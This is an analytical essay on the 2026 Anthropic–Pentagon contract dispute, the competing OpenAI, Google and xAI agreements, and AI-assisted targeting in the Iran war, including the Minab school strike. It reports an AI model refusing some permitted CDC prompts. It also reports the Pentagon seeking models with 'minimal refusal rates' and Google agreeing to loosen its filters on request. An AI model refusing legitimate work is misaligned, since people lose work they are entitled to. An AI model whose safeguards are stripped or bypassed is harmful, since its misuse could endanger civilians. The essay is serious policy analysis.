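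The Pentagon's offers seem more reasonable if one shares its officials' belief that existing rules were enough. Putting those rules in the contract would at least have let Anthropic point to them later. Michael told DefenseScoop that guardrails should suit military uses "so long as they're lawful". He seems to have thought he was being generous by writing down what the law already required. Amodei wanted a promise that would still hold if the rules changed, and Michael was unwilling to give one.

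### The argument from democratic accountability

The Pentagon's main argument is that officials who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces use AI, whereas Amodei answers to Anthropic's directors and investors. Michael told CBS News that no single private company should control the military's rules and policies. This argument applies even to a well-meaning company, because it would still be overruling elected officials.

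Officials also object that a supplier's terms are hard to apply to events that nobody foresaw. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He writes that "operational uncertainty" arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also says the limits are unnecessary because, as its spokesman Parnell wrote, it has no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. However, Michael openly wants autonomy for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would operate partly from space, so Parnell's assurance about weapons cannot be taken literally.

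Anthropic accepts much of the argument about who should make military decisions. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes at the start that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. On this view, a company that declines to sell its product for two purposes leaves the government free to use another company's product for them. Elected officials had also agreed to the limits. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic up to $200 million in July 2025, under Trump, while both restrictions were in force, although Michael blames the Biden administration for the company's early contracts.

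This reply is weaker when the buyer has no other supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model in regular use on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a senior official admitted to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government work. If the only available supplier refuses a use, it can end up deciding a question that officials were supposed to decide. The problem is temporary if other vendors catch up. It gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from several companies at once, but not to demand that each of them accept every lawful use.

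Another reply is that where Congress has not legislated, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to whoever runs the Pentagon, not to Congress. In a February 28 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that Congress should set formal guardrails. Those would meet the democratic objection better than a contract does, but he could not say when Congress would act, and he wanted his own limits to apply in the meantime.

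Some of Anthropic's reasons are harder to defend than others. Officials can defer to a manufacturer's knowledge of its product without giving up authority, as a pilot does when respecting an aircraft's stated maximum speed. But the company also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Values may justify declining a sale, but they give Anthropic no special expertise about what the military should do. Michael also had some personal interest in the dispute. The Next Web notes that financial disclosures show he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival. Congress and the Pentagon's ethics officials can deal with such a conflict, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote on its values.

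### Whether the limits were a veto

Hegseth wrote on February 27 that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael's memorandum claimed that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that "approval role" referred to the disputed remark about telephone calls. Anthropic did not have veto power, because it could not see the military's prompts or shut Claude down on a classified network. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

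Claude could still refuse a request because of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the two limits through safeguards built into its models as well as through contract terms, but the court called the usage policy purely contractual. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal like that during a battle could be serious, but the Pentagon can test models for it. A vendor that has agreed to "any lawful use" may also deliver a model with the same fault.

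The contract could still restrain the military even though Anthropic lacked technical control. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who planned to use Claude for a forbidden purpose would risk putting the department in breach. If Anthropic found out, it could decline to supply its next model, which would hurt a military that wants the newest models quickly. Palantir, which had accepted the terms to offer Claude, would have its own reasons to object. A cautious commander might also avoid a permitted use because it looked too much like a forbidden one.

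Anthropic's limits therefore mostly affected planning, and mostly by people who intended to obey them. A determined official could have broken the rules in secret. The limits would thus have protected the public less than Anthropic's supporters may have hoped, and they threatened an operation already under way much less than Hegseth claimed.

### Amodei's position on China

Amodei wanted Anthropic to work with the military, unlike the Google employees who protested in 2018 to get their company out of "the business of war". His statement of February 26 begins with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries". He says the Pentagon and other national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting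 off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the party.

He is more hawkish on chips than the Trump administration. He has long argued for strict export controls to keep China from buying the advanced processors it needs to train and run competing models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared the administration's plan to allow sales of American AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after meeting him in February, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she would introduce a bill to sharply limit such exports. His position is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted to slow the United States down, though it is not purely patriotic, since Anthropic would gain commercially from controls that held back its Chinese rivals.

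Michael explained the disagreement as partly ideological. He told CBS News that Anthropic's leaders are "afraid of the power of AI", while the Pentagon wants to "treat it like any other technology". That fairly describes one real difference between them. Amodei's fear extends to his own government, and in an essay that January he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He thinks a democracy could beat China and still lose what it was defending. Michael thinks existing laws adequately protect against that danger, and that a written promise to a supplier could leave the country less able to defend itself. Both men wanted the American military to have better AI than China's. In February 2026, the administration favored selling China the chips to build its own AI, and Anthropic did not.

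## The OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements

On February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused, but said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. xAI and Google also accepted lawful-use terms. None of the three companies has published its full agreement, so the public knows the terms only from extracts, leaks and redacted records.

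### The published terms of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI negotiated the deal in a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Tillipman recounts. The company published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under one clause, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Another requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other existing rules, and bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

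The limits in both clauses come from existing rules. If no rule requires human control over a particular weapon, the weapons clause doesn't either.

OpenAI says that its limits would survive a change in the law, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The text also names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act "of 1978", but this doesn't show which version applies, since Congress has amended the statute many times. Unpublished parts of the contract may specify the versions, but Tillipman points out that nobody can assess this without the full agreement.

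On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment in which the Pentagon agreed that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also agreed that this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), use the service without a new agreement.

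The amendment improves on the first version, which didn't mention purchased data, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign company's contacts, the answer might include profiles of a thousand Americans. Tillipman warns that the two sides could argue over whether the ban covers such by-products. A former Pentagon official quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) expected the military to say "whoops, sorry, didn't mean to".

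Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not consider it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. He also doubted that the promise about the NSA was in the contract, because such a term would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson isn't a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published clauses don't define "surveillance".

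### OpenAI's own safeguards

OpenAI's better argument concerns its technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that can flag forbidden requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over this software and that employees with security clearances will stay involved. Anthropic had nothing comparable, since it couldn't see the military's prompts on classified networks. OpenAI claims its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", which may be true of enforcement.

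The safeguards also have gaps. A model in a data center could still pick targets for weapons that remain connected to it. A classifier might recognize a request to rank people by how suspicious their travel looks. But it couldn't easily determine whether the agency had obtained the records lawfully or had a valid foreign intelligence purpose, and the contract's limits depend on those facts.

The role of the cleared employees is also unclear. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under the February 27 amendment, OpenAI engineers are to help government staff install and use the system, and may deploy to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These duties sound more like customer support than supervision. The "System Oversight"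 section might explain what authority the engineers have, but the government blacked out the entire section.

The same lawsuit produced a document that required OpenAI to supply "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. Since neither party has released the final text to support its denial, the safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. OpenAI's signed contract of February 27 has a section with the same heading, which is also blacked out.

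Altman told employees that the government would not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks*. But he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The Pentagon, in his account, seems to tolerate OpenAI's safeguards, and it might stop if a rival's model became as good.

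The contract, as published, also doesn't settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo resolves this in the Pentagon's favor, since its demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" can cover technical limits as well as contractual ones. Trump went further on June 5 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Under the memorandum, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. A vendor that updates its own classifiers can probably do all of these. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has applied any of this to OpenAI's safeguards.

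### Google's and xAI's terms

Google's agreement became public on April 28, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon could use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", including classified work. Reuters could not verify the report, but a Google spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the company had amended its existing contract.

The agreement addresses both contested uses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a clause about autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, and mass surveillance inside the United States. Under the clause, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either one, and the sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

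In Google's clause, "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and "not intended for" describes a purpose without forbidding anything. If the words about human oversight apply to both uses, the clause would also permit supervised mass surveillance of Americans. Another clause denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

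Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, which is the largest known difference from OpenAI's deal. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". On the published evidence he is right, though Google might still object if an official asked it to loosen a filter.

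Much less is known about xAI's agreement. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says that xAI signed "without apparent restrictions". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* says Google's contract language is similar to that in the OpenAI and xAI deals, which would mean that xAI's contract has at least some wording on surveillance and weapons. Neither outlet quotes the contract. Biddle found no oversight section in the xAI and Google records released so far, but the government had not yet released either company's classified-network agreement. Altman, a competitor, guessed that xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

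On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. DW lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. By then, a vendor that insisted on its own limits was competing with many companies that didn't insist on theirs.

### Directive 3000.09

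The "Department policy" in OpenAI's weapons clause is mainly Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. It doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or mines, among other things.

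A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, and no person has to approve each shot. The directive has three levels of autonomy, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* lists as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. Senior officials must review most weapons in the autonomous category before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a staffed base against a sudden mass attack are exempt from that review, so the policy already allows something close to Michael's example of a laser that stops a drone swarm.

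A Pentagon official said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Competition is one reason for leaving the option open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that some senior leaders think the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, while a growing number of governments want to regulate or ban them.

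Anthropic wanted to forbid the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons, even where that use would be lawful. For example, during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, an American commander might launch drones over a stretch of sea that civilian ships have left. The drones stay connected to a data center, where a model compares their video with pictures of landing craft and orders an attack on each match. The weapon is fully autonomous because nobody approves the individual strikes. The system has passed its tests and the senior review, the targets are military, and the commander expects no civilian harm. The attack could comply with both the law of war and the directive, because the commander chose the area, the time and the type of target.

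OpenAI's published contract wouldn't clearly prohibit this attack, since no rule requires a person to approve each target. The contract's limit to cloud deployment, which the company says makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, wouldn't stop these drones because they use the cloud. The only remaining obstacle would be a refusal by the safety stack. Under Google's agreement, the Pentagon could argue that the commander's orders counted as appropriate human oversight.

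The directive may also change. In a June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to update it by September 3 and review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or gave commanders less room to exercise judgement. If the new version required less human control, OpenAI and the Pentagon would quickly have to decide whether "Department policy" in their contract meant the old version or the new one.

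### Purchased data about Americans

No general federal law stops an agency from buying personal data that a company may legally sell. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before obtaining a long record of a person's movements from a phone company. But that case concerned records the government had compelled the company to hand over, and officials have argued that buying data on the open market is different. FISA mostly regulates wiretaps and other collection that the government carries out or compels. The Pentagon's intelligence rules treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available, although an agency still needs an authorized purpose to collect it.

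The Pentagon has used this freedom. The Intercept notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone locations without warrants, a practice its lawyers had approved. A declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also covers the Pentagon's use of commercial data. Senator Ron Wyden says the department has for years bought and analyzed "vast amounts" of Americans' location, web browsing and other data.

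OpenAI seemed not to know that the Pentagon can legally analyze commercial data at scale. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let it do so, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, answered, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." Her mistake weakens OpenAI's assurance that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, because officials could sincerely say so while thinking that analyzing purchased data isn't surveillance.

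A second example shows the difference. A military counterintelligence office buys a year of location and browsing records covering 20 million phones in the United States. It asks a model to profile every owner and flag those who resemble past recruits of Chinese intelligence. The office has a foreign intelligence purpose and, under the government's reading of the law, needs no warrant. Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance would apply because almost everyone in the records is an American who isn't suspected of anything.

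The first version of OpenAI's contract would probably have allowed this search, since it has a defined purpose and so is not "unconstrained". The amended version seems to forbid it, and this is the clearest case of OpenAI's terms being stricter than the law. The office could reply that it was deliberately searching for spies and only incidentally searching everyone else, and OpenAI would have to contest that reading.

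### The terms compared

| | Contract limit | Technical safeguard | Who interprets the law | If the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Trained refusals; no view of classified use | The limits don't depend on what is lawful | The limits stay |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes; no "intentional" domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where existing rules require it | Cloud only; the company says it controls classifiers and refusals | The Pentagon, at least at first | The company says today's standards still apply; the published text is unclear |
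| Google | Any lawful government purpose; "should not" be used for either contested purpose without human oversight | Filters that Google must adjust on request | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Permitted uses probably change with it |
| xAI | Any lawful use; other terms unknown | Unknown | Presumably the Pentagon | Permitted uses probably change with it |

### Resignations and protests

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. She thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. Altman's admission that the deal was rushed supports her complaint. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. The pressure had some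 effect, since OpenAI amended its contract within three days of announcing it.

OpenAI replied that its restrictions are in the signed agreement. A spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the company supports legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". OpenAI had also argued that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI, and had said it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the industry. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

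Google's employees had less success. Their letter to Pichai against classified work drew more than 600 signatures, many from DeepMind, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. News of the deal broke the day after the employees published the letter. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable". According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), two DeepMind researchers' departures renewed the criticism in October, and the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to.

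Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement to employees. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Google supports work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. Hardly anyone had objected to those uses. The employees were worried about what else "any lawful government purpose" would permit, which the spokesperson did not address.

Some critics of the deals don't want companies to set the limits either. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions in war "that are ultimately state obligations". Hegseth could agree with that, but Khlaaf also worried that "minimal refusal" would mean a model with few or no safeguards.

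### What a contract can govern

Tillipman mainly argues that contracts are the wrong tool for these questions. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can change it without public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did over a weekend. Ordinary federal purchasing rules wouldn't help a vendor much in a dispute, because it would typically have to keep supplying the product and seek compensation later. Under an "other transaction", the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. Congress could set limits that apply to every vendor and last longer than one agreement.

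She also explains why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI after refusing Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to define the forbidden uses itself, whereas OpenAI defined them using laws and policies that the government interprets, so the Pentagon gave up very little. An official who believes that elected governments should make these decisions would consider this arrangement correct, and it has the advantage that companies don't have to interpret the Fourth Amendment.

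Google has let the Pentagon decide which uses of its models are acceptable. Its agreement still includes a statement of what the models are not intended for, but Google cannot veto uses and must adjust its filters at the Pentagon's request. xAI appears to have left this decision to the Pentagon too.

OpenAI's agreement is harder to assess. Its amendment on purchased data sets a limit of its own, though a loosely worded one, and its weapons clause adds almost nothing to existing policy. The safety stack could matter more than either clause, because OpenAI could use it to stop the drone attack or the search of 20 million phones before any lawyer got involved. But OpenAI would then be blocking a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, under a contract that permits all lawful purposes and a presidential memorandum against vendors who can prevent use. Altman has told his staff that operational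 decisions are not theirs to make, which suggests that OpenAI would probably give way.

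## AI targeting in the Iran war

An AI vendor that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to decide which lawful uses are wise. The war with Iran is the best public evidence of how well the military makes those decisions. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets* noted that American forces still used Claude in the attack because it was built into Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reported that the US military had never before used generative AI at scale to select targets and plan strikes.

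### How Maven turns data into strikes

CSIS describes Maven in enough detail to follow a target through it:

1. The software gathers intelligence onto one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.
2. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects of interest and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
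3. A language model, which was Claude at the time, answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of these detections. It can also help them interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action.
4. Another algorithm ranks the forces that could strike the target. Users can compare them by time, distance and fuel.
5. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

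People check the labels, pick the targets, choose the weapons and give the orders. But software influences which targets a commander sees and in what order. A building can also get onto a target list without being detected by a camera, because an old intelligence record identifies it as military.

Many news stories treated Claude and Maven as the same thing. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported instead that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times account fits Maven's design better. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) and Defense One (2026) also warn against treating Claude as the main driver of American targeting.

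### Scale and speed

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports an April 8 White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported almost all American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters.

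Officials praised the speed of AI targeting. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sift "vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans always make the final decision (Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and now do everything in one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

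A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war, so this average doesn't show how long an officer spent on each target. The figures also measure only output, not errors, which is a more serious gap. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The models have very likely improved since then, but the public can't tell by how much.

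### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children. Its March 18 release gave 168 dead, and a United Nations fact-finding mission later reported 157, including 123 children. Amnesty found that the attack struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in an adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

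The site had once been a military facility. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and wrote a note about it, but the strike's planners never saw the note because the military's systems did not share the information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. The change was also visible to people outside the military. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes satellite images that showed new walls and a separate entrance, as well as public information about the school. Comparing old and new images could have revealed the difference, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

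By March 11 a preliminary US inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the school strike and had relied on outdated targeting data. A formal investigation followed, with interviews of everyone from the planners to those who fired the missiles (Michigan Public, 2026). Cooper said on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but the Pentagon has still not published it. CNN reported that the Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November 3 midterm elections to release the findings. O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, more than three weeks after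 the vote, that they remained unreleased.

Independent investigators have reached harsher conclusions. The UN mission's nonbinding report found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime (NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026)). It also concluded that American forces had acted recklessly before this strike and another on a sports center in Lamerd, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Recklessness is different from intending to hit a school, and Trump has said nobody did it "on purpose". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty both concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires even when an attacker honestly believes a target is military.

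### What is known about AI's part in the strike

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

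Semafor's sources blame people and old data, and the two accounts are compatible. People left a wrong record in a database, software passed it on with a recommendation, and other people approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His assessment agrees with everything else that has come out.

Claude was running inside Maven during the first day's strikes, but no public evidence shows that it read, summarized or recommended the Minab record. The American inquiry examined whether AI models were to blame, according to The New York Times. Its unpublished report may show what part, if any, Claude played and how long anyone spent reviewing the target.

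The US military has made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency and checked the site against databases that had an old address for the embassy. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. So it's hard to say that slower planning would have saved the children in Minab. It would have given people more time to examine the site, but they might not have used it for that.

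More AI might even have helped, because a language model connected to the right files could have found the 2019 note in seconds. Central Command seems to agree. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes so that Maven can flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. But Maven still cannot correct an error in the military's official databases.

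### Amodei's answer

In June, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei about the Minab strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty International also quotes him as saying that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

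He is right about the limits, since the strike was abroad and, by every account so far, a person approved it. The strike on Minab could have gone ahead in the same way even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits exactly as Anthropic wanted. The two sides spent months negotiating over Michael's hypothetical missile attack and Amodei's fears about future weapons, but the military's most harmful known mistake with AI-assisted targeting involved a use that both considered acceptable.

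The weapons limit also requires a human decision but sets no standard for how carefully it is made, so an officer who approves a list of targets after a glance satisfies it. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 has a similar weakness, since it doesn't specify how much human judgement is "appropriate". A vendor could try to write a stricter term, such as requiring someone to compare recent images of any building before a strike. That would protect civilians better than a ban on full autonomy, but it would also put a software company in charge of targeting procedure, which is roughly what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting.

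The interview also shows how little a vendor can see of the military's use of its model. More than three months after the strike, the chief executive of the company that made the model could not say whether the military had used it. Even his statement that a human made the final call must have rested on what officials and journalists had said. If an officer had let the software launch a strike on its own, the company would probably have learned about it from the press, if at all.

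### The case for trusting the military's judgement

Anthropic's lack of information also supports the Pentagon's position, because a company that can't tell whether its product was involved in an attack is badly placed to judge the attack. Officers know where friendly troops are, what the enemy is likely to do next, and what harm a delay would cause. Much of this information is secret and changes by the hour, so a usage policy can't account for it.

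The armed forces also have procedures that no vendor can reproduce. Before a planned strike, intelligence staff identify the target and estimate the harm to nearby civilians, and a military lawyer can advise on whether the attack is lawful. A commander then weighs the expected military advantage against that harm and can be court-martialed for the decision. An engineer at a vendor would face no comparable penalty if a badly worded limit on a model led to soldiers' deaths.

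The changes to Maven suggest that the military can learn from its errors. It also strengthened its procedures for updating target information before commanders authorize a strike. Only the military could have done this, because the fault lay in its own records. A single disaster among 13,000 targets doesn't prove that the military's judgement is generally bad or that the other strikes were sound, since the Pentagon has not published how many of those hit the wrong place.

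In Gallup's 2025 survey of confidence in institutions, about six in ten Americans expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, while only about a quarter expressed that much in large technology companies. The survey is sound, but it predates the war and did not ask who should set limits on military AI. People can admire the armed forces and still want a law, or even a supplier, to forbid them from doing certain things.

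### The case against unconditional trust

The argument from procedure depends on the procedures still being in place, but the administration had weakened several of them before the war. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and studying the risks to them in depth. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, as Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). It also lowered the level of command that could authorize lethal force, widened the categories of permitted targets and fired inspectors general. Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, as Zhang reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026).

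Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school in Minab, partly because their staff had been cut. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They may be biased in favor of the program, since some of them probably worked on it, but checking whether a building is still military was one of its main purposes. Hegseth, who promised to fight with "no stupid rules of engagement", could answer that voters chose a president with these priorities. That establishes his authority to make the cuts, but not whether officers make good decisions with less help.

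A person's approval can also become a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that militaries may trade human consideration for speed as these tools become normal.

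Experiments support the worry. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about two thirds of the time. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers only about 50 percent, no better than chance. The participants were not trained officers, and they had little to go on except a faint memory, which makes anyone easier to sway. But a planner who has a doubtful record of a target and a confident AI recommendation may be in a fairly similar position.

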